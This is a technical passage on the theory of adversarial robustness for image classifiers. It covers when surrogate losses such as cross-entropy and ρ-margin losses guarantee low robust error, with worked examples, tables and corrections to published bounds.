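An attack lowers every margin by γ times the length of w. If w points 60° above the horizontal axis, the margins under attack are 0.40 and 0.34, so the robust error is zero. But the adversarial cross-entropy is lowest when w points 5.5° above the axis, where the margin under attack is 0.90 for the common example and −0.52 for the rare one.

| Direction of w | Length of w | Adversarial cross-entropy | Robust error |
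|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5° | 1 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.514 | 0 |
| 5.5° | 10 | 0.261 | 0.05 |
| 60° | 10 | 0.019 | 0 |

With a length of 1, no example can have a loss near zero, so raising the margin of the common example from 0.40 to 0.90 reduces the total loss by more than getting the rare one wrong increases it. With a length of 10, both examples can have a small loss, and a mistake adds a large one. The minimiser becomes perfectly robust once the limit on the length of w exceeds about 4.6. Weight decay and other penalties on large weights push networks toward the cases in the first two rows.

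Awasthi and colleagues ran a similar experiment for their 2021 paper, with γ = 0.1 and w again of length 1. The positive examples lie on a vertical segment that rises from the horizontal axis at 0.109, and the negative examples lie on its reflection through the origin. The horizontal direction has zero robust error, but the minimiser of a logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, pointed 76° away from it and had a robust error of 7.6%. The hinge, ramp and sigmoid losses did about as badly. Awasthi and colleagues take such results as evidence that surrogates can fail even when zero robust error is achievable. For cross-entropy, the fixed length of w causes the failure. If w can be c times as long, the horizontal direction has a worst margin of 0.009c, and its adversarial cross-entropy goes to zero as c grows. But c must be about 510 to bring the loss down to 0.01, so a moderate penalty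 on the weights would break the guarantee here.

The same paper proves that, in the realizable case, a supremum-based loss is consistent for a distribution if the lowest robust error in H is zero, some classifier in H attains the lowest ordinary surrogate risk of all measurable functions, and the loss is calibrated. The ρ-margin function can meet these three conditions with one-layer ReLU networks. Cross-entropy fails the second because its risk on such data approaches zero without reaching it, and the third because convex losses are not calibrated under attack, which the paper also proves.

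Neither failure matters for the scaling argument. Calibration must hold for all label probabilities, including evenly split ones, which do not occur when robust error can be zero. The argument also does not need a classifier that attains the minimum if others come arbitrarily close. The theorem and the scaling argument therefore suit different losses and different sets H. The theorem can allow bounded scores if the loss reaches zero at a finite margin, as the ρ-margin function does, but cross-entropy needs unbounded scores.

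A loss that is an upper bound on the robust error does not necessarily carry a guarantee. Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2023 that TRADES can fail on a realizable problem, again with linear scores of fixed length.

### Are images far enough apart?

A perfectly robust classifier exists if images of different classes are always more than 2γ apart, because their perturbation balls then do not overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances, defined as the largest difference in any pixel, on four image collections. These include SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of the ImageNet classes.

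| Dataset | Usual γ | 2γ | Smallest distance between classes in training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceeded 2γ after Yang and colleagues removed a few images. Three of the 73,257 SVHN training images were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy, and Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two noisy images.

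Their proof that a robust classifier exists constructs one by giving each label a score equal to minus the distance from x to the nearest point of that class. If the classes are at least D apart, an attacked input is within γ of its own class and at least D − γ from any other, so its margin is at least D − 2γ. These scores are continuous and can be multiplied by any c, as the scaling argument requires. For the CIFAR-10 training images, D − 2γ is 0.150, and c = 50 is enough to bring the adversarial cross-entropy down to 0.005 or less.

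*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net with one hidden unit per training example can represent a perfectly robust classifier for any dataset whose classes are far enough apart. The units of such a net compute distances instead of the usual weighted sums. For ordinary networks, Awasthi and colleagues remark in their 2023 paper that it is not hard to reach 100% accuracy under attack by training on the training and test images together.

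These measurements cover finite collections of images, but the theorem is about the distribution they come from. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but can't increase it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that this distance falls from 0.27 in a subset of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to 0.212 in the full training set, and from 0.88 in 10,000 MNIST digits to 0.737 in the full set. For a collection of traffic signs with 43 classes, it reports a distance of 0.07, barely more than the 0.063 that γ = 8/255 requires. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect robustness on the distribution. They argue that very close images of different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

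Even if the distribution is realizable, a learner may be unable to find the robust classifier. The distance-based construction uses the exact region that each class occupies, but a learner has only a sample of training images. The one nearest to a new photograph of a cat may well show a dog, even if that image is far away. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any training set size, there is a family of distributions for which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. In these distributions, one weak feature makes ordinary classification easy, but a small perturbation erases it. A robust classifier has to rely on the other features, and the training set is too small to learn the rule from them.

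Networks in practice are much less robust than the distances between classes allow. In the subset of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the classes are at least 3.61 apart in Euclidean distance, so perfect robustness on those images is possible up to a radius of 1.8. The best provably robust network that Dai and colleagues list has an error of 0.6 at a radius of 1.0. Yang and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks did much better under attack on training images than on test images. Consistency doesn't explain the gap between training and test images, because it concerns the risk on the true distribution.

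### Rates for two classes

When the lowest robust error is positive, the inequality with log 2 no longer implies consistency, and the available results cover only two classes. Natalie Frank's *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives three bounds, each with weaker assumptions and a weaker conclusion than the one before. All three compare a classifier with the best measurable classifier.

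The first guarantee applies when the lowest possible robust error is zero. In that case, the robust error is at most the surrogate risk divided by the loss at a score of zero, which is log 2 for cross-entropy.

The second allows noisy labels if they stay clearly noisy in one direction after the attack. Move the two classes by an attack that is optimal against cross-entropy, and let η be the probability of "cat" at an attacked input. If η is always at least α away from ½, for some α > 0, then

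T(h) − T⋆ ≤ 2.62 / ( log 2 − E(½ − α) ) · ( S(h) − S⋆ ),

where E(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a label with probabilities p and 1 − p. The constant 2.62 is (3 + √5)/2, and Frank says that it may not be the best possible.

| Label probabilities after the attack | α | Factor on the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.40 | 7.1 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.25 | 20 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.10 | 130 |
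| 51% and 49% | 0.01 | 13,000 |

As α shrinks, the factor grows like 1/α², in keeping with the failure of cross-entropy when attacked labels tie.

In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie on two intervals of a line that are at least 2γ apart. "Cat" has probability 75% on one interval and 25% on the other. The adversary gains nothing by moving any input, so α = ¼. If training brings the adversarial cross-entropy within 0.001 of its minimum, the robust error is within 0.02 of its minimum of 0.25.

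The condition is hard to check because it concerns the attacked data, and it can fail even when the labels are clear before the attack. In the example with cats at 0 and dogs at 1.5, the original labels are certain, but after the optimal attack every point is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Frank leaves open which assumptions on the original data would be enough.

The third bound needs only that attacked inputs with equally likely labels have probability zero, the condition under which cross-entropy is consistent for a two-class distribution with a density. It therefore covers every such distribution for which consistency holds, but its rate depends on how much of the attacked data is nearly tied. Let H(z) be the probability that η is within z of ½, or the smallest concave function above it if that probability is not concave in z. For small excess losses t, the bound on the excess error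 is

6 ( Λ + √( −2e H(Λ) log(2H(Λ)) ) ), with Λ = 𝒯⁻¹(t/6),

where 𝒯 is the function from the bound for ordinary cross-entropy, so that Λ is about √(t/3).

Suppose two equally common classes on a line are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means 1.4 apart, and γ = 0.2. The optimal attack moves the means to 1.0 apart, and H(z) is at most about 2.8z. The bound then shrinks roughly like the fourth root of t, but its constants are so large that the bound drops below 1 only when the excess loss is under about 0.0000002. Frank attributes the sixes to the method of proof, and nobody has shown how much better a bound could be. For now, the result proves that some rate exists but has no practical value for a trained network.

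Frank also cites a 2023 result by Li and Telgarsky that bounds the excess error for convex losses if one may choose the decision threshold after training. Choosing the threshold this way removes the difficulty on the shared ball, where the linear classifiers have a robust error of 1 with a threshold of zero. Moving the threshold beyond all their scores makes them constant classifiers, which have a robust error of ½.

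Replacing α with the most probable label's lead over the runner-up does not extend the second bound to more classes. On the three discs with γ = 1.2, the optimal attack leaves label probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 at every attacked input, so the lead is 0.05. Yet a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial cross-entropy can have a robust error of 1.

### The highest loss can hide an error

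The inequality with log 2 uses the highest loss in the ball. Projected gradient descent finds a point with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest, so the average loss reported during training may be too low. An average of 0.10 at the points the attack found does not show that the robust error is below 0.144.

One way to make the inequality usable is to limit how fast the scores can change. If moving an input by γ changes each score by at most Lγ, the worst-case loss at x is at most

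log( 1 + Σ exp( h(x, y′) − h(x, y) + 2Lγ ) ), with the sum over the rival labels y′,

and anyone can compute this from the scores at x alone. Dividing the average by log 2 then gives a valid limit on the robust error of the data used. ℓ∞-distance nets satisfy the condition with L = 1 by construction, and multiplying their scores by c makes L equal to c.

Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss an error, as in the first section's example with the labels "cat", "dog" and "fox". With n classes, a correctly classified point has a loss below log n and a misclassified one has a loss of at least log 2, so the search can miss only errors with a loss between those values. This range is empty for two classes and grows with n, extending to 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. With ten classes, for example, a correctly classified point where all labels have nearly equal probabilities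 has a loss near 2.30, while a misclassified point where two labels share almost all the probability can have a loss near log 2, or 0.69.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three labels and linear scores. At an input (x₁, x₂), the labels have scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The original input is (0, −1), the first label is correct, and the adversary can move the input by up to 0.8.

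| | Input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Lowest margin | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | No |

The adversary maximizes the cross-entropy by lowering the true label's score and keeping the scores of the other two labels equal. To cause an error, it has to lower the true label's score by less and raise one of the other two scores above it.

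When a surrogate replaces the error in adversarial training, the inequality still holds for the value of the highest loss. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that this replacement removes all guarantees on robustness is therefore too strong. A search for the highest loss can return a correctly classified point while an error exists elsewhere in the ball, so counting mistakes at the returned points can underestimate the robust error. But the highest loss in the example is 0.97, well above log 2, so its value does not falsely indicate robustness. The argument for the realizable case also holds, because it uses only that value.

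### Attacking the margin and training on cross-entropy

As a remedy, Robey and colleagues propose giving the adversary and the network different objectives. For each wrong label j, the adversary looks for the point x′ in the ball that maximises h(x′, j) − h(x′, y), then keeps the point with the largest difference over all wrong labels. The network minimises cross-entropy at that point. They call this a non-zero-sum game because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. They name the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and the training method BETA-AT.

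The attack searches the ball for the point where the margin of the true label is lowest. If the margin there is negative, the attack has found an error. If it is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in the ball, so no error exists there. This guarantee holds for any network, provided that the search is exact.

The inequality with log 2 also applies to the new objective, because the attack finds an error whenever one exists and the cross-entropy at an error is at least log 2. The new average loss is no higher than the adversarial cross-entropy, which uses the highest loss in the same ball, so the resulting bound on the robust error is at least as tight.

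The new objective is still not consistent in general. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin, so the two attacks select equally bad points and the shared-ball counterexample applies unchanged. The counterexample also holds with more classes. The margins of "cat" and "dog" at an input add up to at most zero, and an attack can only lower them, so the average loss cannot fall below log 2, which the linear classifiers approach. Robey and colleagues list a consistency analysis of their method as future work.

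They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with γ = 8/255, using ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. They attacked each trained network in five ways and reported the accuracy under each. Since any successful attack reveals a true error, the lowest of the five figures is the best estimate of robust accuracy. The table gives that figure for the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images and for the final checkpoint. The number of steps refers to gradient steps in each training attack.

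| Training method | Accuracy without attack (best checkpoint) | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA-AT gains less than one percentage point over standard adversarial training when both use ten attack steps and are compared at their best checkpoints. The difference is larger at the end of training because standard adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls. BETA-AT's robust accuracy barely falls. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the mismatch between cross-entropy and the error. Their results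 fit this explanation but do not isolate the mismatch as the cause, since BETA-AT also searches much more thoroughly for an attack on each training point. It follows a separate path for every wrong label, so one step takes about nine times as many gradient calculations on CIFAR-10 and would take 99 times as many on a dataset with 100 classes.

BETA evaluated trained networks almost as well as AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. On nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 networks, its estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster on average. With the same number of steps as BETA, APGD-T, an older attack that also targets particular wrong labels, found at least as many errors on all nine networks. The benefit seems to come from trying the wrong labels one at a time, which evaluators already did before the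 non-zero-sum formulation provided a reason for it.

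## Which multiclass losses have proved bounds under attack?

All four families of multiclass losses have H-consistency bounds under attack if the ρ-margin function replaces the convex function inside them. Awasthi and colleagues proved such bounds for max, sum and constrained losses in 2022. In 2023, Awasthi and colleagues extended the sum-loss result to a wider class of functions, and Mao and colleagues proved bounds for comp-sum losses. The constant in the published comp-sum bound is wrong, but the correct one appears in the proof.

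### Why the ρ-margin function works

For a number ρ > 0, the ρ-margin function is

Φ_ρ(t) = min{ 1, max{ 0, 1 − t/ρ } }.

It equals 1 for every margin up to zero, falls along a straight line, and equals 0 from ρ onwards.

If all the data lie at one input where "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, scoring "cat" clearly above "dog" lowers the expected ρ-margin loss but raises the expected cross-entropy. With ρ = 1, as the score lead t goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the expected margin loss ½Φ_ρ(t) + ½Φ_ρ(−t) falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5, while the expected cross-entropy rises from 0.693 to 0.724 to 0.813.

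The difference comes from the flat part of the ρ-margin function. With a convex function, when the score for "cat" rises above the score for "dog", the loss on dogs rises by at least as much as the loss on cats falls, so the expected loss is lowest at a tie. The ρ-margin function is already at its maximum of 1 at a tie, so the loss on dogs cannot rise any further.

This removes the failure on the two-class shared ball:

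| Classifier on the shared ball | Adversarial cross-entropy | Adversarial ρ-margin loss, ρ = 1 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, slope 1 | 1.346 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, slope 0.01 | 0.698 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "cat", by a margin of 0.1 | 0.694 | 0.95 | ½ |
| Always "cat", by a margin of 1 | 0.813 | 0.50 | ½ |

The linear classifiers have a loss of 1 at every slope, twice the minimum, so no sequence of them can approach the lowest risk. For two classes, Frank and Niles-Weed showed that this condition is necessary and sufficient for consistency.

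### The four bounds

All the bounds have the form

T(h) − T⋆ ≤ K · ( S(h) − S⋆ + gap(S) ) − gap(T),

where T is the robust error, S is the risk of the supremum-based loss, and K is a constant. They hold for every distribution and every h in H, and they count ties as errors.

Each bound requires H to be symmetric, meaning the score functions of all labels come from one common set. Two also require H to be locally ρ-consistent, which means that for every input x, some classifier in H ranks the labels in the same order throughout the ball around x and keeps the scores of any two labels at least ρ apart there.

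| Loss with the ρ-margin function | K | Condition on H besides symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 1 / min(1, M/ρ) | None |
| Sum | 1 | Locally ρ-consistent |
| Constrained | 1 | For every input, some classifier with zero-sum scores keeps all labels except the most probable one at −ρ or below throughout the ball |
| Comp-sum | 1 / Φ^τ(1) | Locally ρ-consistent |

M measures how large a margin the classifiers in H can keep over a ball. Φ^τ is the outer function of the comp-sum loss, so Φ^τ(1) = log 2 when τ = 1. For comp-sum losses, K is the corrected value.

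The bounds are linear, so if both gaps are zero and K = 1, a classifier whose surrogate risk is within 0.02 of the minimum has a robust error within 0.02 of the minimum. For ordinary cross-entropy without an adversary, the same excess loss guarantees only an error within 0.2 of the minimum. Positive gaps, which are common when classes overlap, weaken the guarantee.

All four proofs start from the robust error at a single input x. Let a be the label that h predicts at x, let q be the true probability of a, and let p be the probability of the most probable label. If h keeps a positive margin for a throughout the ball around x, its robust error at x is 1 − q. Otherwise the error is 1, because h is already wrong at x if the true label is not a, and the adversary can make h fail somewhere in the ball if it is. When some classifier in H is robust at x, the lowest possible error is 1 − p, because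 H is symmetric and so contains a classifier that is robust at x and predicts the most probable label. The excess error is then p − q if h is robust at x, and p if it is not. The proofs must then show that the excess surrogate loss at x is at least 1/K times the excess error.

### The max loss

The max loss applies Φ_ρ to the margin, and the adversary looks for the point in the ball with the lowest margin. Let m be the lowest margin of the predicted label a. Every other label has a margin of at most zero at x, so its loss is 1. The expected loss at x is therefore

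1 − min(1, m/ρ) · q if m is positive, and 1 otherwise.

This is the robust error at x, except that a margin below ρ earns only partial credit.

Let M(x) be the largest value of m that any classifier in H can reach at x. The lowest expected loss is then 1 − min(1, M(x)/ρ) · p. For every classifier, 1 minus the expected loss is at most min(1, M(x)/ρ) times 1 minus the expected error, so the excess loss is at least min(1, M(x)/ρ) times the excess error. The constant M in the table is the smallest M(x) over the inputs where some classifier in H is robust. At the other inputs, both losses equal 1 for every classifier, so both excesses are zero.

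Suppose a linear model has biases between −B and B. With all weights set to zero, it can give one label the score B and the others −B, a margin of 2B at every input. No choice of weights gives a larger margin at the input 0, so M = 2B if the data can include that input. For example, K is 2 when B = 0.25 and ρ = 1. If the biases are unlimited, K is 1 for every ρ.

For many sets H, the scaling argument from the realizable case gives a bound for the max loss without any gaps, even when no classifier has zero robust error. The loss is 1 whenever the adversary succeeds, so T(h) ≤ S(h). If we multiply the scores of a continuous classifier h by a growing number c, the loss falls to zero wherever h is robust and stays at 1 everywhere else, so S(c·h) tends to T(h). If H contains only continuous classifiers and is closed under scaling, it follows that S⋆ = T⋆ and

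T(h) − T⋆ ≤ S(h) − S⋆

for every distribution. Linear models and networks without limits on their weights satisfy these conditions.

The same argument shows why this guarantee does not make training easy. With large scores, the ρ-margin loss is almost identical to the adversarial zero-one loss and about as hard to minimise. It is also flat outside the interval from 0 to ρ, so an example whose margin is clearly negative contributes no gradient. Training methods based on these bounds therefore use smoother upper bounds on the losses.

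### Sum and comp-sum losses

With the correct sign, the adversarial comp-sum ρ-margin loss is

sup { Φ^τ( Σ Φ_ρ( h(x′, y) − h(x′, y′) ) ) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ }, with the sum over the rival labels y′.

The inner sum adds 1 for each incorrect label that scores at least as high as the true label, and a fraction for each one that scores lower by less than ρ. For τ = 0, the outer function leaves this sum unchanged, which gives the sum loss. For τ = 1, it takes the logarithm of one plus the sum, so the loss cannot exceed log n for n classes.

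Mao and colleagues prove the bound by comparing h with a classifier that ranks the labels at each input x by their true probabilities, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ.

1. **Choose the comparison classifier.** Local ρ-consistency supplies a classifier that keeps the labels in one order, at least ρ apart, throughout the ball. By symmetry, we can exchange the roles of the labels until the order matches the probabilities.
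2. **Compute its expected loss.** The label in place k has k − 1 rivals above it, and each adds 1 to the count. Those below are at least ρ behind and add nothing. Its loss is Φ^τ(k − 1) at every point of the ball, so the adversary gains nothing by moving, and the expected loss is Σ p_k Φ^τ(k − 1).
3. **Bound the loss of h from below.** Let q_k be the true probability of the label that h ranks in place k at x. Even if the adversary leaves x alone, that label has a loss of at least Φ^τ(k − 1). If h is not robust at x, some rival catches up with its top label somewhere in the ball, and the loss of that label is at least Φ^τ(1) instead of 0. The expected loss of h is therefore at least Σ q_k Φ^τ(k − 1), plus q₁Φ^τ(1) if h is not robust.
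4. **Compare the two orders.** By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products is smallest when the largest probabilities meet the smallest weights. Apply this to the weights Φ^τ(1), Φ^τ(1), Φ^τ(2), …, Φ^τ(n − 1), in which the first weight is Φ^τ(1) instead of 0. Correcting for that change gives Σ q_k Φ^τ(k − 1) − Σ p_k Φ^τ(k − 1) ≥ Φ^τ(1) · (p₁ − q₁).

Steps 3 and 4 together show that the excess loss is at least Φ^τ(1) · (p₁ − q₁) if h is robust at x, and at least Φ^τ(1) · p₁ if it is not. In both cases, the lower bound is Φ^τ(1) times the excess robust error. Because this relation is linear, averaging over inputs gives the theorem without Jensen's inequality.

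Suppose "cat", "dog" and "fox" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at x, and τ = 1. The classifiers in the table keep their labels at least ρ apart, except where "cat" and "dog" swap places in the third row.

| Order of the labels in the ball | Expected loss | Excess loss | Excess loss / log 2 | Excess robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, fox everywhere | 0.428 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, cat, fox everywhere | 0.566 | 0.139 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
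| Cat first at x, dog first elsewhere, fox always last | 0.774 | 0.347 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fox, dog, cat everywhere | 0.757 | 0.330 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The bound is exact in the second and third rows. It is loose in the last row because sum and comp-sum losses depend on the complete ranking of the labels. The loss there also penalises the classifier for placing "cat" below "dog", which doesn't affect the robust error once "fox" is first. For the same reason, the scaling argument for the max loss fails here when there are more than two classes. However large the scores are, the loss still depends on how many rivals are ahead.

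The proof uses only the facts that Φ_ρ equals 1 up to zero, equals 0 from ρ onwards and is never negative, so its shape in between does not matter. In their 2023 paper, Awasthi and colleagues state the bound for adversarial sum losses, again with K = 1, for any non-increasing function on the interval from 0 to ρ that starts at 1, ends at 0 and has a limited slope. One example is half a cosine wave, ½(1 + cos(πt/ρ)), which has no corners. The bound does not depend on the slope limit, but the smooth versions of the loss do. By the argument above, the same functions also work in comp-sum losses.

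### Constrained losses

In the constrained loss, where the scores at each point sum to zero, each incorrect class adds 1 to the loss if its score is zero or higher, and adds nothing if its score is −ρ or lower.

The best classifier gives every label except the most probable one a score of −ρ or lower throughout the ball. The most probable label then has a positive score, because the scores sum to zero. The loss is 0 if that label is the true one. Otherwise the loss is 1, because that label is the only rival with a positive score. The expected loss is therefore 1 − p, which equals the lowest robust error at x.

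For any other classifier h, the scores at x sum to zero, so the highest score, which belongs to the predicted label a, is at least zero. Every label other than a therefore has a loss of at least 1, and together these labels contribute at least 1 − q to the expected loss. If h is not robust at x, the loss of a must also be at least 1.

The proof in Zhong's thesis does not properly establish this last point. It replaces the supremum over the ball with the loss at x, and adds a penalty for failures elsewhere in the ball, which the loss at x does not measure. The theorem is still correct. If h is not robust, then at some point of the ball a rival scores at least as high as a. A rival therefore has the highest score at that point, and this score is at least zero, so the loss of a there is at least 1. The excess loss at x is then at least the excess robust error, so K = 1.

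### Which models satisfy the conditions

Awasthi and colleagues list three kinds of set H that meet the conditions for every ρ: all measurable functions, linear models with unlimited biases, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer and unlimited biases. Classifiers that ignore their input are enough to show this. If all the weights on the input are zero and the biases give the labels constant scores ρ apart, the scores have the same order and spacing at every point, whatever the perturbation radius γ.

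When biases are limited, ρ must be small enough. The 2022 and 2023 papers speak of a suitable choice of ρ, and for linear models it is easy to calculate. If biases lie between −B and B, then n constant scores can be at most 2B/(n − 1) apart, and at the input 0 no linear model can do better. The constrained loss needs scores of −ρ for the rivals and (n − 1)ρ for the remaining label, so ρ can be at most B/(n − 1). With B = 1, the limits are:

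| Number of classes | Sum and comp-sum losses | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The max loss has no such limit, because only one label has to lead. A large ρ merely increases K.

The sum loss can be inconsistent when ρ exceeds the limit. In one example, all the data lies at one input with four labels, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Scores range from −½ to ½, and ρ is 1, although the limit is ⅓. Scoring the first label ½ and the other three −½ gives a loss of 0.6 · 3 = 1.8, because for each of those three, all the other labels score at least as high. Scoring the first two labels ½ and the last two −½ gives the minimum loss, 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 3 = 1.6. The first two labels tie at this minimum, so a classifier's loss can be arbitrarily close to it while the adversary can still change which of them scores higher.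 The classifier's robust error is then 1, although 0.6 is possible. With ρ = ⅓, evenly spaced scores in order of probability reduce the loss to 1.0, and the bound holds again. The max loss works for either value of ρ.

The definition of symmetry is stricter than the proofs need. It requires that the score function for each label can be chosen freely, as in the networks that Awasthi and colleagues use as an example, which have separate weights for each label in every layer. Ordinary image networks do not satisfy this definition because all the labels share one set of features. But the proofs only need to exchange the roles of the labels, and in an ordinary network we can do that by exchanging the labels' weights in the last layer. The bounds therefore cover these networks too.

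Awasthi and colleagues also write that if H is symmetric, then so is the set of its softmax outputs. This holds under the same reading, because labels can still be exchanged even though probabilities must add up to one and so can't be chosen freely for each label. However, when the scores in the loss are softmax probabilities, ρ has to be very small. Keeping n probabilities at least ρ apart requires a total of at least ρn(n − 1)/2, so ρ must be below 2/(n(n − 1)), which is 0.022 for ten classes and 0.0002 for a hundred.

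### The constant in the comp-sum bound

Mao and colleagues state the comp-sum bound with Φ^τ(1) as the multiplier K. Their proof shows that the excess loss is at least Φ^τ(1) times the excess robust error. Bounding the error therefore requires dividing by Φ^τ(1), but the last lines of the proof multiply by it. Since Φ^τ(1) is less than 1 for every τ above zero, the stated bound is stronger than the one they proved.

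The printed bound is also false. A counterexample has all the data at one input, with a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and τ = 1. Both gaps are zero because there is only one input. If "cat" leads by ρ throughout the ball, the surrogate risk is 0.3 log 2 = 0.208 and the robust error is 0.3, both the lowest possible. If "dog" leads by ρ instead, the surrogate risk is 0.7 log 2 = 0.485 and the robust error is 0.7. The excess loss is therefore 0.277 and the excess error is 0.4. The printed bound would limit the excess error to 0.693 · 0.277 = 0.192, less than half its actual value. Dividing by 0.693 instead of multiplying gives exactly 0.4, so the reciprocal is the correct constant and no smaller one would work.

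The next table repeats the calculation for other values of τ. Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.4 in their main experiment on adversarial training.

| τ | Printed multiplier | Correct multiplier | Printed limit on the excess error | Actual excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

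The error affects every loss except the sum loss (τ = 0), whose constant equals its own reciprocal. For τ = 1, the correct multiplier is 1/log 2, the same factor as in the inequality between the robust error and adversarial cross-entropy, and it arises for the same reason.

The error also reverses the apparent effect of τ. The printed multiplier falls as τ grows, so a larger τ appears to give a better guarantee for the same excess loss, but the correct multiplier rises. Most of this rise occurs because a larger τ makes every loss smaller. If we divide each loss by Φ^τ(1), so that it equals 1 when one rival is ahead of the true label, K becomes 1 for every τ. The losses then differ only in how much they increase with further rivals. The second rival adds 1 for τ = 0, 0.58 for τ = 1 and 0.33 for τ = 2.

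Zhong's January 2025 thesis repeats the theorem and the proof with the same wrong multiplier. In both works, the corollary for the smooth version of the loss has the same error. Correcting the multiplier doesn't change the main conclusion, because the bound is still linear and still implies H-consistency when the gaps vanish.

Both works also print the definition of the loss with the wrong sign. They apply Φ_ρ to h(x′, y′) − h(x′, y), the score of another label minus the score of the true label. Under this formula, the loss would be highest when the true label scores ρ above every other label and zero when it scores ρ below them all, so training would push the true label's score below the others. The sign is correct in both works' general definition of comp-sum losses and in the proof of the bound. Anyone who implements the loss from the printed formula has to reverse the difference.

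## How much do these bounds guarantee when classes overlap?

The four bounds imply consistency only when both minimizability gaps vanish. Under attack, the gaps can be positive whenever images of different classes lie within 2γ of each other, even if all measurable classifiers are allowed. Elementary calculations show that the max and constrained losses are still consistent, but sum and comp-sum losses can favour a classifier whose robust error is higher than necessary.

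### What remains of the bound

The gaps persist because a supremum-based loss depends on the scores throughout a ball around each input, and the best scores for one input may be bad for another if their balls overlap.

Zhong's two-class formula for the gap of the adversarial zero-one loss extends to more classes. By a lemma in the thesis, if H is symmetric and some classifier in H is robust at x, then t⋆(x), the lowest achievable error at x, is one minus the probability of the most likely label. Over all measurable classifiers, this holds at every input, because a constant classifier is robust everywhere. Averaging over x gives the lowest ordinary error, so for any number of classes

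gap(T) = lowest robust error − lowest ordinary error.

The earlier example has two normal distributions with means 1 and −1, and γ = 0.5. The lowest robust error is 0.31 and the lowest ordinary error is 0.16, a gap of 0.15 even though every measurable classifier is allowed.

If we write out the definitions of the gaps in the four bounds, S⋆ and T⋆ cancel, which leaves

T(h) ≤ E[t⋆(x)] + K ( S(h) − E[s⋆(x)] ).

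The theorem therefore compares h with an ideal in which every input has its own classifier, and there may be no single classifier that comes close to it.

Suppose the input determines the label, as it nearly always does for photographs. Then t⋆(x) = 0, since always predicting the right label for x is robust at x. The lowest surrogate loss s⋆(x) is also zero, because a constant classifier can score that label at least ρ above the others. The bound becomes

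T(h) ≤ K · S(h).

The bound follows without a theorem because, whenever an attack succeeds, another label scores at least as high as the true one, which makes the loss at least 1/K. For the comp-sum loss with τ = 1, the constant K is 1/log 2, and adversarial cross-entropy satisfies the same inequality with the same constant. Since adversarial cross-entropy is not consistent, an inequality of this form cannot establish consistency when classes overlap. Consistency depends on how low S can go and which classifiers bring it that low.

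### The case for vanishing gaps

The papers that prove the bounds discuss the gaps briefly. Awasthi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the gaps are zero in practice, in particular when the problem is realizable and the surrogate meets a natural condition. Mao and colleagues, also in 2023, wrote that the gaps are zero "in most common cases", as in the non-adversarial setting, and Zhong's thesis repeats the sentence. This comparison is misleading because the gaps over all measurable classifiers vanish for every distribution in the non-adversarial setting, but do not always vanish under attack.

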